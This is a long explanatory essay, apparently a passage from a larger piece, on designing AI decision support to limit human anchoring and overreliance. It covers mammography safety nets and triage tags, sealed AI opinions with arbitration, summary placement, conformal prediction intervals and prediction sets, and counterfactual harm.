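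The safety net can't correct a radiologist who wrongly judges a healthy woman's examination suspicious. It shows no alert in that case, so it can only increase the number of women recalled. In PRAIM, 337 of the 541 women recalled after an accepted alert did not have cancer.

### Help that nobody opens

Putting the AI's answer behind a button removes unwanted alerts, but it relies on users to know when they need help. They will presumably click it mostly when they feel unsure, so it does little to catch mistakes they haven't noticed. Buçinca and colleagues included such a button among their forcing designs, but their experiment was too small to show how well it worked by itself.

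This matters especially in screening. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, notes that people miss a high proportion of targets that appear only rarely. A radiologist who has just read hundreds of healthy mammograms has little reason to suspect she has missed something in the next one. Suppose the radiologist in the example consults the AI only on the 500 examinations she finds hardest, and these include 2 of her 10 missed cancers. If the AI flags half of the missed cancers, she finds one more cancer, compared with five if she follows up every automatic alert, but she sees seven or eight false alerts instead of 149.

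People may also leave AI help unopened for reasons unrelated to their judgment. In PRAIM's control group, the AI's score was high enough for an alert in 3,140 examinations, but neither radiologist was using the software that could have shown it. Some of the radiologists had switched programs to get a better zoom or an easier conference, so they got no warning.

A hospital can run the AI in the background on every case to check whether low use is doing any harm. If radiologists rarely open the output but do equally well on the cases where they don't, the low use is harmless. If the unopened outputs would have caught many of their mistakes, requiring a button press to see the output is the wrong design for that task. The hospital could then show the output automatically on some cases, or have an algorithm choose when to offer it.

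### Leaks through tags and worklists

Hospitals often use AI to decide which images a radiologist should read first. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by radiology societies from the US, Canada, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, lists this kind of triage separately from concurrent and second-reader use. But a radiologist who knows how the AI sorted the list already knows something about its assessment of each case.

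PRAIM shows how much a tag can reveal. Across both groups, the AI tagged 57% of examinations as normal. Radiologists found cancer in 0.17 per 1,000 of these and in 14.2 per 1,000 of the rest, more than 80 times the rate. The tag therefore acts as a recommendation and its absence as a warning, even though the program shows no marks on the image. PRAIM's safety net hides the AI's assessment of the most suspicious examinations until the radiologist has finished, but she can already see that they lack the tag.

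Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may make automation bias useful by discouraging radiologists from recalling healthy women. The unadjusted recall rates don't support this. Among examinations tagged as normal, radiologists recalled 12.3 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 10.8 in the control group.

The tag may also have led radiologists to miss cancers. Among these examinations, they found 20 cancers in the AI group, or 1.3 per 10,000, and 25 in the control group, or 2.3 per 10,000. Automation bias would produce such a difference, but the difference is borderline statistically significant and could also reflect which radiologists chose the AI software. If the tag caused the whole difference, radiologists missed about 16 cancers because of it, far fewer than the 204 they found after alerts.

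Radiologists read tagged examinations in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for those with no tag or alert. PRAIM didn't measure reading times without AI, so it can't separate the tag's influence from the ease of the images. Vara's program can also present the tagged examinations one after another for faster reading. That would make it easy to stop looking closely, especially for a tired radiologist. Brady and colleagues warn that fatigue may worsen automation bias.

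On the other hand, reading these examinations carefully may not be worth the effort. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read them, the workload would have fallen by 57% and the AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group. A hospital that accepts this reasoning should openly drop the human reading, because a hurried reading of a list labelled "normal" takes up radiologists' time and gives the impression of an independent check that may not exist.

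A hospital that wants independent readings can shuffle the list and hide each tag until the reading is finished. Shuffling is harder when the order matters medically, as with a possible stroke. The program could move only the urgent cases forward and leave the rest in random order, so that the order reveals its assessment of fewer patients.

### Sealed opinions and a third reader

With a sealed opinion, the AI and a human reader classify each case separately. If they agree, that answer is final. If they disagree, another person decides, a step called *arbitration*. The first reader never sees the AI's answer, so it can't anchor them, and they have no reason to defend their own recorded answer against it.

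*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compares two workflows for screening photographs of the back of the eye. It reconstructs both by combining an AI's output with stored labels from three retina specialists, who had independently labelled 6,904 photographs from a Seoul hospital for three diseases. In the conventional workflow, two specialists read each photograph and the third settles disagreements. In the other, the AI replaces one of the first two readers. This reduced the average number of human readings per photograph from 2.00–2.10 to 1.02–1.11.

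The share of diseased photographs that each workflow identified was:

| | Two specialists first | AI and one specialist first |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 97.4% | 95.9–96.8% |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 98.2% | 98.5–99.4% |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 84.5% | 84.2–95.0% |

The ranges show how the results varied with the specialists who worked alongside the AI. The differences for the first two diseases could be due to chance. For macular degeneration, on which the specialists often disagreed with one another, two of the three combinations with AI found significantly more cases. But they also classified up to 2.2% of healthy photographs as diseased, compared with almost none for specialists alone.

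The comparison favours the conventional workflow, because its three specialists also helped to define the correct answers. Where all three had agreed from the start, their answer became the standard, so the conventional workflow could not be wrong in those cases. A bias in the other direction is also possible, since two of the four researchers work for VUNO, which makes the AI.

Arbitration corrected most of the AI's false alarms, including at least 90% of those for diabetic retinopathy and nearly all of those for vein occlusion. It was much worse at correcting missed cases. Of the 67 photographs with macular degeneration that the AI missed, it recovered between 2 and 20, depending on the specialists. A case the AI misses goes to arbitration only if the first specialist spots the disease, and the arbitrator must then spot it too. If the signs are faint enough for the AI to miss, one of the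 two specialists may well miss them too. Withholding the AI's opinion keeps specialists from copying its errors, but they can still make the same errors independently.

The researchers settled disagreements with a label that the specialist had recorded without knowing about any dispute, so the final answer was simply a majority vote. A real arbitrator knows that the AI and the first reader disagreed, and this can be a strong hint even if the program hides who gave which answer. Baek and colleagues set the AI to miss very few cases, which led to many false alarms. For vein occlusion, the AI and the first specialist disagreed on about 500 photographs, and the AI had given 492 false alarms. An arbitrator would soon learn that disputed photographs are almost always healthy, and might then dismiss a rare real case. Mixing in diseased photographs on which the AI and the first reader had agreed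 would weaken the hint but require more human readings.

Hiding who made a judgment is also different from hiding the judgment. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes an experiment in which radiologists reviewed the mammograms of 220 women with a first reader's marks visible. For half of the cases, the researchers didn't disclose whether a person or an AI had made the marks. Withholding the source removes any special deference to AI, but the marks can still anchor the radiologist.

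### Documenting the evidence first

Forensic examiners face a similar problem when they compare a smudged fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's print. If an examiner looks at the suspect's clear print first, she may start to see its features in the smudge. *Linear sequential unmasking* is a procedure that controls the order in which she receives information:

1. She examines the crime-scene print alone and documents the features she can see and how sure she is of them.
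2. She receives the reference material, in this case the suspect's print.
3. She compares the two. If she changes her description of the crime-scene print, she records the change and keeps the original.

The procedure guards against circular reasoning, in which the suspect's print shapes the examiner's reading of the evidence and that reading then seems to confirm a match. A laboratory can also have a colleague hold the case file so that the examiner doesn't learn of a suspect's confession, which has no bearing on what the print looks like.

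This differs from most estimate-first workflows because the examiner documents features before reaching a verdict. In breast imaging, a radiologist could describe the shape and edges of a lesion, without calling it benign or malignant, before seeing the AI's assessment. She could then accept that assessment without retracting a diagnosis, which might make her less attached to her first answer. If the AI's assessment rested on a jagged edge that she had recorded as smooth, she would also know where to look again. This is a conjecture, and writing full descriptions would take longer than choosing a category.

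The comparison between the two fields has limits. A fingerprint examiner needs the reference print to do her job, whereas a radiologist can diagnose a lesion without AI. Forensic procedures can also reveal information that could bias the examiner. If a database search lists possible matches with the most likely first, the order is itself a recommendation, and the laboratory would need to shuffle the list before the examiner sees it.

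### Placing a summary below its sources

Websites can put an AI summary below the material it summarises, so that people read the evidence first. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how reading order affected the ratings 278 online participants gave to four products they might buy for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale after reading its description, again after seeing either an AI summary of customer reviews or four actual reviews, and a third time after seeing the other source. The researchers edited real Amazon summaries to make them clearly positive or negative.

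The summary moved participants' attitudes in its direction by an average of about 0.9 points when they saw it before the reviews, but by only 0.4 points when they saw it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second, so the smaller effect of a later summary isn't just due to participants having already made up their minds. When the two sources conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews.

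Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones, especially when people saw them before the reviews. In that position, a negative summary lowered attitudes by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by 0.3. A false or exaggerated complaint at the top of a page could therefore harm a seller considerably.

Participants often didn't notice the summary's influence. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had changed their rating more. The reverse happened in only about 5%. Helpfulness and influence aren't the same, but the imbalance suggests that distrusting AI summaries doesn't stop people from being swayed by them. If so, moving the summary may work better than adding a warning.

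The experiment measured how far ratings moved immediately after each source, so it doesn't establish that the order changed participants' final opinions. Someone who lowered their rating after a negative summary could raise it again after reading positive reviews. The products also had no correct rating, so a larger influence wasn't necessarily worse. A summary of thousands of reviews can be better evidence than the four that a shopper happens to read.

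Moving a summary down a real page would probably have a weaker effect than the experiment suggests. Participants had to go through the sources in a fixed order, whereas a shopper can scroll straight to the summary. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people who saw an AI summary above their search results were less likely to click on the results. Placing the summary lower could reduce this drop in clicks, but people who want a quick answer would take longer to find it, and some would never scroll that far.

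## Showing a range instead of a single number

The designs so far control when, or whether, the user sees the AI's answer. A program can also change the form of the answer. If it shows a range instead of a single number, the user gets help from the start but still has to decide where in the range the true value lies.

Suppose a shop manager estimates that she will sell 200 units of a product next week. A forecasting program predicts 240 and shows a range of 225 to 255, labelled 80%. This range is a *prediction interval*, which is meant to contain the true value for a single case with a stated frequency. If the program produces many such ranges, actual sales should fall inside 80% of them. The share of ranges that do contain actual sales is the *coverage*.

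A confidence interval for an average looks like a forecast range but is usually much narrower. Suppose the program has records of 100 comparable weeks, in which sales averaged 240 with a standard deviation of 11.7. An 80% confidence interval for the average runs from 238.5 to 241.5, because 100 weeks are enough to estimate the average precisely. Sales in individual weeks vary much more than that. A manager who mistook this interval for a forecast of next week's sales would trust the program far too much. Some researchers also use "confidence interval" for a forecast of a single event.

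A confidence score gives the probability that a particular claim is true, such as a 90% chance of selling more than 225 units. The manager can't tell from it whether to expect 230 or 400. Buçinca and colleagues showed some of their participants a confidence score rather than a range. A verbal hedge such as "probably around 240" is even vaguer, because people disagree about what "probably" means and nobody can check how often sales fall within "around 240."

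### Calculating a range from past errors

*Conformal prediction* is a method that uses a model's past errors to size its ranges so that they reach a chosen coverage. For the shop, it works like this:

1. The program predicts sales for nine past weeks that it did not learn from, and records how far off each prediction was.
2. It sorts the errors: 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 15, 30.
3. It adds one to the number of errors and multiplies by the coverage it wants, rounding up if necessary. For 80%, that is (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, so it takes the eighth smallest error, 15.
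4. It adds 15 to the new prediction and subtracts 15 from it, which turns 240 into 225 to 255.

The extra one in step 3 stands for the coming week, which will bring the number of errors to ten. If that week is like the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, from smallest to largest. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest, which means it is no larger than 15. This works even for a bad model, because its larger errors produce wider ranges.

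*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) sets out the same rule for sets of labels. The rule requires the past and new cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order.

Nine errors don't support much precision. For 90% coverage, the program has to use the largest error, which widens the range to 210 to 270. For 95%, the rule requires a tenth error, which doesn't exist. The program would need at least 19 past weeks to give any range at that level. The 80% coverage is also an average over the sets of past weeks the program might have drawn. With nine errors, there is about a one in eight chance that the margin's long-run coverage is below 65%.

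Even with plenty of data, ranges can contain the true value as often as intended overall but much less often for a subgroup. Suppose one week in ten contains a public holiday. If the ranges cover the true value in 85% of ordinary weeks and 35% of holiday weeks, overall coverage is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80%. Ding and colleagues describe this problem in plant identification, where a method can meet its overall target while often leaving out rare species, including threatened ones.

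The program could calibrate holiday weeks separately, but with only three on record, it couldn't give a finite 80% range. Ding and colleagues propose averaging the group's own cut-off with the overall one. For an 80% target, this guarantees only 60% overall coverage, although coverage stayed close to the target in their tests.

Coverage can also fail when conditions change. If a rival shop closes and the program's errors double, a margin of 15 would cover only four of the nine doubled errors. The manager can also break the guarantee by opening the forecast only in weeks she finds hard to predict. Those weeks may be hard for the program too, in which case the range will miss more often than its label suggests.

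### How much weight a range deserves

To judge whether people use a range well, researchers need to know how far it should move them. Suppose the manager's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 20, the program's errors are unrelated to hers, and both follow a normal distribution. An 80% range then extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the prediction, so a margin of 15 implies a standard deviation of 11.7 for the program's errors. With uncorrelated errors, the formula for the best weight on the AI becomes

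best weight = 20² / (20² + 11.7²) ≈ 0.74

She should therefore move from 200 to about 230. If the program had shown 240 plus or minus 60, she should have moved only to about 206:

| AI's 80% range | Best weight on the AI | Best final estimate | Error at the best weight | Error if she always moves halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 ± 15 | 0.74 | 230 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| 240 ± 30 | 0.42 | 217 | 15.2 | 15.4 |
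| 240 ± 60 | 0.15 | 206 | 18.4 | 25.5 |

If she always moves halfway toward the program's estimate, however wide the range, her error still falls well below 20 with the narrowest range, but with the widest she does worse than if she had ignored the program. A range helps her mainly if she gives more weight to narrow ranges than to wide ones.

These weights assume that the two sets of errors are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.3, the best weight rises to 0.83 for the narrow range and falls to 0.06 for the wide one. The weights also assume that the range is accurate. If the program shows a margin of 15 when 60 would be correct, and the manager gives its estimate the recommended weight of 0.74, her error rises to about 35.

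### Finding a number to copy

A range might cause less anchoring because it gives the manager no single value to copy, but she can easily take the midpoint. The midpoint may not be the program's best guess, because some ranges are lopsided. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, used one forecast of COVID-19 deaths with a 95% range of 140,000 to 158,000. Its midpoint is 149,000, but the model's best guess was 146,000.

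The manager might also treat the nearest end of the range as a number to move to, and stop there. With a range of 225 to 255, she goes from 200 to 225, which gives the program a weight of 0.63. With a range of 180 to 300, her estimate is already inside and she doesn't move. This rule gives the program less weight than it deserves in both cases, but it isn't bad, because it responds to the width of the range, which moving halfway does not.

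Most tested displays also keep the best guess on screen. McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, had 95 people, mostly students and researchers, estimate the monthly rents of seven apartments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Like Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the researchers used an estimate-first workflow. After their first estimate, some participants saw only a model's predicted rent. The others also saw a curve showing the predicted probability of different rents, with a line marking the average. The curve was narrow, wide, lopsided or double-peaked.

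On average, the people who saw no curve ended up farthest from the model's prediction. Even the double-peaked curve didn't move people away from the average, although it showed that a rent near the average was very unlikely. A participant who had read the curve correctly might have chosen one of the peaks. The participants may have taken the marked average as the answer and ignored the curve.

The evidence is weak, however, because differences this large between the five groups would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how far they moved from their first estimates. Because the researchers treated the model's prediction as the true rent when awarding bonuses, the experiment can't show whether following the model made anyone more accurate.

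### Seeing how unsure the AI is

A range might also reduce anchoring because it shows the AI's uncertainty. A manager who sees 180 to 300 has an obvious reason not to rely on 240. But showing uncertainty can make advice more persuasive, perhaps because an advisor who admits uncertainty seems more honest or competent.

The best evidence comes from the 12 experiments by Gaertig and Simmons, which had 17,615 participants in total. In each experiment, people made predictions, saw a best guess from a statistical model or a human advisor, and then decided whether to follow it. For some of them, a range accompanied the best guess. They earned a bonus for accurate answers. In most of the experiments they chose between their own prediction and the advice, but in two they could revise their prediction by any amount, so the researchers could calculate weights of advice. Some of the results were:

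| Task | Measure | Best guess only | Best guess with range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in American football games | Weight of advice | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| COVID-19 deaths by a future date | Weight of advice | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Other people's preferences | Chose the advice | 34.8% | 40.6% (75% range), 40.8% (95% range) |
| Hits in baseball games, random advice | Chose the advice | 31.1% | 35.4% |

The increase in the football experiment could be due to chance, but the others were statistically significant. In 11 of the 12 experiments, people followed advice more often when it came with a range, though the increase was often only a few percentage points. In the preferences experiment, they also rated the advisor as more accurate when they saw a range, although the best guesses were the same.

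More reliance was usually desirable, because the model outperformed participants wherever the researchers had designed the advice to be good. In one baseball experiment, however, the advice was random and participants' own predictions were better, yet a range still made them more likely to follow the advice. In another, the researchers varied the quality of the advice. Participants followed good advice more often than random advice, but the effect of adding a range did not depend on the quality. A range can therefore increase overreliance when it doesn't reflect the AI's real errors.

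Gaertig and Simmons also report that the 75% and 95% ranges had almost identical effects. A 95% range is wider than a 75% range because it is meant to contain the truth more often, even if the advisor's uncertainty is the same. The researchers calculated both ranges from a survey's margin of error, so the two implied roughly the same uncertainty and, by the benchmark above, deserved about the same weight. The result therefore doesn't show that people ignore uncertainty.

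A better test is to vary the uncertainty. The narrow curve in the rent experiment had a standard deviation of $80 and the wide one $250. For someone whose own errors had a standard deviation of $250, the best weight on the model would be 0.91 with the narrow curve and 0.5 with the wide one. The people with the narrow curve ended up closest to the model, as they should have, but those with the wide curve ended up at least as close as those with no curve. McGrath and colleagues had too few participants to measure whether people adjusted by the right amount.

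The effect of a range may depend on whether the user's own estimate falls inside it. In the COVID-19 experiment, about a quarter of first estimates did. Adding the range lowered the weight of advice from 0.43 to 0.37 for those participants and raised it from 0.49 to 0.56 for the rest. People seem to have used the range to check whether their own answer was reasonable. Someone whose estimate falls outside a 95% range has good reason to doubt that estimate, provided such ranges contain the true value about 95% of the time.

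This analysis was exploratory, and the pattern was less consistent in the sports experiments. In the largest, with 3,842 participants, people whose predictions fell inside the range chose the model's guess 26.5% of the time when shown the range and 23.6% when not, so the range made them more likely to abandon their own reasonable predictions. Across the experiments, the range increased reliance on the model more clearly among people whose predictions fell outside it.

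Users may also need time and attention to take in a range. McGrath and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which intervals around a prediction increased trust only when participants had little else to think about.

### Leaving room for the user's own knowledge

Finally, a range might make people more likely to add what they know. Suppose the manager has heard that roadworks will block the street outside her shop next week, but the program has no information about them. She could choose 225 from a range of 225 to 255, whereas she might feel that she had to either accept or reject a single prediction of 240.

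However, the range reflects the program's errors in weeks that were mostly free of roadworks. If the closure will cut sales to 150, a manager who treats 225 as the lowest reasonable answer is still anchored, but to the edge of the range instead of the middle. By contrast, a wide range such as 180 to 300 lets her claim that the program supports ordering 290 units when she already wanted to order that many because the supplier offers a discount.

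A program could reduce the first problem by listing what the forecast takes into account. The manager would then know that she has to adjust for the roadworks herself, and that her estimate may have to fall outside the range.

There is little evidence on whether ranges help people use private knowledge, because experiments rarely give participants any. In the rent experiment, people who had lived in or around Cambridge made first estimates closer to the model's and revised them less. Their final estimates were about as close to the model's as everyone else's were. These results combine all five displays, so they don't show what the curves contributed. It is also hard to tell whether the former residents knew anything the model didn't.

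### Effects on decisions

A range can help with a decision even if it doesn't reduce anchoring. Suppose each unit the manager fails to stock costs her twice as much as each unit left over. She should keep adding units until the chance of selling the next one falls to one in three. If the forecast is 240 with an 80% range of plus or minus 15, she should stock about 245 units. If the range is plus or minus 60, she should stock about 260. Both orders are about a third of the way from the midpoint to the top of the range. She couldn't work out either order from a single prediction of 240.

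People don't necessarily use the information in a range. Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson (2010), in *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?*, gave participants a single forecast, a 50% range or a 95% range of next week's demand for a series of products. Producing too little cost twice as much per unit as producing too much, or the reverse. The ranges didn't improve decisions, and participants who saw them adjusted less appropriately to the unequal costs. They may have aimed for the middle of the range or not known how to turn a range into a production quantity. Goodwin and colleagues calculate that a simple rule of thumb applied to 85% ranges would have led to nearly optimal decisions, so participants may have mainly lacked a method for using the ranges.

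In a later experiment (*When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand...*), Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal found that participants made production decisions farther from the optimum when they received optimistic and pessimistic stories about the future along with past sales.

Research on weather forecasts is more encouraging. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies, including work by Joslyn and LeClerc, in which people made better decisions with well-calibrated probabilities, such as the chance of rain, than with a yes-or-no forecast. In a game described by McGrath and colleagues, players deciding when to salt roads earned more when the snow forecast had error bars, but adding explicit probabilities didn't increase their earnings further. In a farming game,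 players did best with a display simpler than the full distribution.

Uncertainty displays suit these games. A player has to decide whether a risk is large enough to act on, so the chance of snow matters more than the most likely amount. A pathologist who has to report a single percentage of tumour cells may benefit less from such a display.

One promising display is the *quantile dotplot*, which shows possible outcomes as a small number of equally likely dots. If the manager's program showed 20 dots for its forecast of 240 plus or minus 15, each dot would stand for a 5% chance, with two dots below 225 and two above 255. She could estimate her chance of selling more than 250 units by counting the dots above 250, which would be about four, or 20%. The chart can leave out a best guess, so that she has no obvious number to copy. In a 2018 experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, summarised by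 McGrath and colleagues, people used forecasts to decide when to leave for a bus. Their performance improved over time with every display, and those using dotplots performed most consistently.

Marusich and colleagues tested dotplots in a different kind of task. In their first experiment, 445 online participants made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a student would pass a class. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's prediction, and some also saw the AI's estimate of how probable that prediction was. Participants were more accurate with the probability than with the prediction alone, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). In the second experiment, 600 participants saw either a single probability or a spread of probabilities, drawn as a dotplot or as a needle on a dial. There was no detectable difference in accuracy between these displays.

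The second result isn't surprising. If an AI estimates that a student has a 78% chance of passing, it makes sense to predict a pass whether or not the display also shows a range of 70% to 86%. A range for a quantity such as sales gives people more reason to change their answer.

The gain in the first experiment also doesn't establish better independent judgment. The AI was right in 76% to 88% of cases, depending on the type of prediction, and did at least as well as nearly every participant, so participants could have improved just by following it more often. Of the 148 people who saw the probability, 7 were more accurate than the AI, compared with 2 of the 150 who didn't see it, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had also used the correct answers to ensure that the probabilities were of high quality, which nobody can do for a system in real use.

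Professionals may respond differently from online volunteers. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports a small experiment with experts who used forecasts to plan staffing. They were significantly less confident in their decisions when the forecast included its uncertainty. Adding the forecast's past performance didn't significantly restore their confidence. The paper notes that in earlier research, intervals increased both confidence and the use of advice. It suggests that the specialised users and setting may explain the difference.

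Lower confidence can lead to better or worse decisions. A planner who learns that a forecast could be far off may sensibly book an extra nurse, but she may also stop using a forecast that is better than her own guess. Researchers would have to compare staffing decisions with actual demand to know which happens.

### Measuring anchoring itself

Few of these experiments measure anchoring directly. Gaertig and Simmons, and McGrath and colleagues, had everyone record an estimate before seeing any advice, so they measured how willing people were to revise. The experiments on weather and production measured the quality of decisions. Neither approach shows how a range affects someone who sees it before thinking about the case. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), a review, concluded that researchers did not understand well how people perceive uncertainty about quantities, such as that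 shown by error bars.

A direct test would show managers the AI's output from the start. One group could see 240, another 225 to 255, and a third 180 to 300, with no best guess alongside either range. A fourth group would work without AI. For some products, the researchers would deliberately set the forecast far from the true value. They could then compare each group's average estimate with the no-AI group's. If ranges reduce anchoring, a misleading range should shift estimates less than a misleading number. The researchers would also have to check how much less a range helps than a single number when the forecast is good, since people who ignore a range won't be misled by it but won't benefit from it either.

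Such a test should include professionals. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) tested uncertainty displays on 296 members of the public and warns against assuming that experts start from the same behaviour. A shop manager who forecasts sales every week may know from experience how often the true value falls outside a range, but a volunteer with seven apartments to price has no chance to learn this.

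## Offering several options instead of one recommendation

A program can show uncertainty about a quantity, such as sales or rent, by giving a range. When the answer is a category, such as a diagnosis, it can offer several possible answers instead. The user then has no single answer to copy and must look at the case to choose one.

Suppose a doctor photographs a dark spot on a patient's skin. A program gives a probability of 0.55 that it is an ordinary mole, 0.25 that it is melanoma, a dangerous cancer, 0.12 that it is a keratosis, a harmless growth, and 0.08 that it is a basal cell carcinoma, a cancer that rarely spreads. The doctor could get several options in any of these formats:

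| Format | What the doctor sees | What she still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | 1. Mole, 2. Melanoma, 3. Keratosis | Whether the program is nearly sure of the first option or barely prefers it |
| Prediction set | Melanoma, mole (in alphabetical order) | Which of the two is more likely |
| Several advisers | Program A: mole. Program B: melanoma | Which program to believe, and whether they tend to make the same mistakes |

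A *prediction set* is a list of possible answers meant to contain the true one with a stated frequency. Unlike a ranked list, which usually has a fixed length, it is longer when the AI is less certain.

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) describes an existing Google tool that suggests several skin conditions based on photographs and a patient's history. The paper cites a study in which the tool improved doctors' and nurses' diagnoses in one of every 8 to 10 cases.

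### Building a prediction set

Conformal prediction can size a set in much the same way as it sizes a range. The program looks at past cases it did not learn from and notes the probability it gave to the correct diagnosis in each. Suppose there are nine such cases, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.81, 0.74, 0.60, 0.47, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.04. For 80% coverage, the rule from the shop example picks the eighth value, 0.15. The program then shows every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15:

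| | Mole | Melanoma | Keratosis | Basal cell carcinoma | Diagnoses shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This patient | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 2 |
| A clear case | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 |
| A doubtful case | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 4 |

With more diagnoses to choose from, the set could be empty. If the program gave eight diagnoses 0.125 each, none would reach the threshold. Straitouri and colleagues avoid this by always keeping the most likely label. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) explain in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* that an empty set usually means a very ambiguous case under this scoring rule, but extreme confidence under some others. A doctor could not tell from a blank space on her screen which of the two it meant.

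The threshold also doesn't account for how harmful a mistake would be. If melanoma had a probability of 0.12, the program would leave it out, although many doctors would want a biopsy at a much lower probability. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that the value of prediction sets for human decisions remains hard to establish because it is unclear how coverage relates to the decision maker's goals. A set also hides how likely each option is, so the doctor sees the same two diagnoses whether their probabilities are 0.55 and 0.25 or 0.40 and 0.40.

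### Lenient and strict sets

With a *lenient* set, the doctor may choose a diagnosis that the program did not offer. With a *strict* set, the form accepts only "mole" or "melanoma".

A strict set sounds like a poor way to protect judgment, but it can make people more accurate. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the doctor alone diagnoses 76 of 100 patients correctly, and the program's set contains the true diagnosis for 95 of them:

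| Correct diagnoses | True diagnosis in the set (95 patients) | True diagnosis left out (5 patients) | All 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 74 | 2 | 76 |
| Strict set | 86 | 0 | 86 |
| Lenient set | 81 | 2 | 83 |

The strict set gains her 12 correct answers by ruling out some of the wrong diagnoses she would have made, but she loses the 2 she would have got right when the program left out the correct diagnosis. The lenient set lets her recover those 2, but here she also leaves the set for 5 patients whose diagnosis she would have picked correctly from it. Being able to leave the set helps only if she makes that mistake fewer than twice in the 95 cases. She therefore needs to be very good at recognising when the program has left out the correct diagnosis, a skill people often lack with single recommendations.

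The strict set improves accuracy by making part of the decision for the doctor. When it contains only one diagnosis, she just confirms the program's decision. If the threshold were so high that every set contained one diagnosis, her accuracy would equal the program's. If every set contained all four diagnoses, she would be working alone.

Requiring a doctor to choose from the program's set of diagnoses also makes the program's failures harder to notice. The hospital's records can't show that she suspected something else, so if the program began to leave out a type of cancer, they would still show full agreement. A hospital could keep the restriction but add a "none of these" button that sends the case to a colleague. The doctor could then object without being able to replace the program's options with a mistake of her own. She could also record a diagnosis before seeing the set, though she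 might then become attached to it.

### Counterfactual harm

The 2 patients whom the doctor would have diagnosed correctly without the strict set illustrate what Straitouri and colleagues call *counterfactual harm*. A system causes it when the user would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. For one case, the harm is

harm = max(0, right alone − right with the set)

where each term is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average over all cases is the rate of harm, here 2%. Average accuracy can rise while some patients end up worse off, because the measure doesn't subtract the patients whom the set helps.

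Nobody can observe this harm directly, because a doctor can't make a first diagnosis of the same patient both with and without the system. Straitouri and colleagues therefore assume that a doctor who can pick the true diagnosis from a longer list can also pick it from a shorter list that still contains it. Under this assumption, a strict set harms her only when she would have been right alone and the set leaves out the true diagnosis. A hospital can count those cases from her unaided answers before it switches the system on.

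The assumption might fail, since a doctor who would have correctly diagnosed a mole unaided could become alarmed when she sees melanoma as one of only two options. Straitouri and colleagues also consider a weaker assumption, that shorter lists help people on average, which researchers can test in an experiment. This assumption gives only limits on the harm, and in the example the lower limit is still 2%. For the 95 patients whose diagnosis is in the set, it means that at least as many of the doctor's answers become right as become wrong. Since 21 of her unaided answers for these patients were wrong, at most 21 right answers can become wrong, which puts the upper limit at 23%. A hospital that wanted to keep harm below 5% couldn't tell from these limits whether it had succeeded.

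A designer can also set the threshold to keep the estimated harm below a chosen level. When Straitouri and colleagues applied their method to human answers from two earlier studies, they found a trade-off between accuracy and harm. A designer who wants the highest accuracy may therefore have to accept that people will get some answers wrong that they would have got right without the system.

### Experiments with prediction sets

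Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) ran the largest comparison of strict and lenient sets, reported in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*. They had 2,751 online participants make 194,407 predictions about 1,200 distorted photographs, each belonging to one of 16 categories, such as chair, clock or boat. They worked out every set their method could produce for each photograph. In the strict version, participants saw only the labels in the set. In the lenient version, they could also choose "Other" and pick any remaining label.

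People alone were right 76.0% of the time and the AI alone 84.8%. Strict sets led to higher accuracy than lenient ones at every competitive level of coverage. When a set contained the correct answer, smaller sets also led to higher accuracy, except on the easiest images. This supports the weaker of the two assumptions about harm, at least for this task.

The result may depend on the AI being more accurate than the participants, because a strict set limits them to the AI's options. The participants were also members of the public looking at everyday objects. A skin specialist may have better reasons to choose an answer outside the set, such as a patient's account of how a spot has changed. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call for experiments with doctors and other experts.

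They also designed an algorithm that learns the best coverage from users' answers. When someone picks the right label from a set, the algorithm infers that she would also have picked it from any smaller set that contained it. With 120 images for calibration, there are only 120 thresholds to compare, and each answer gives information about at least half of those still in question, so about seven answers can replace 120. But the algorithm has to try poor thresholds on real users, which in a hospital would affect real patients.

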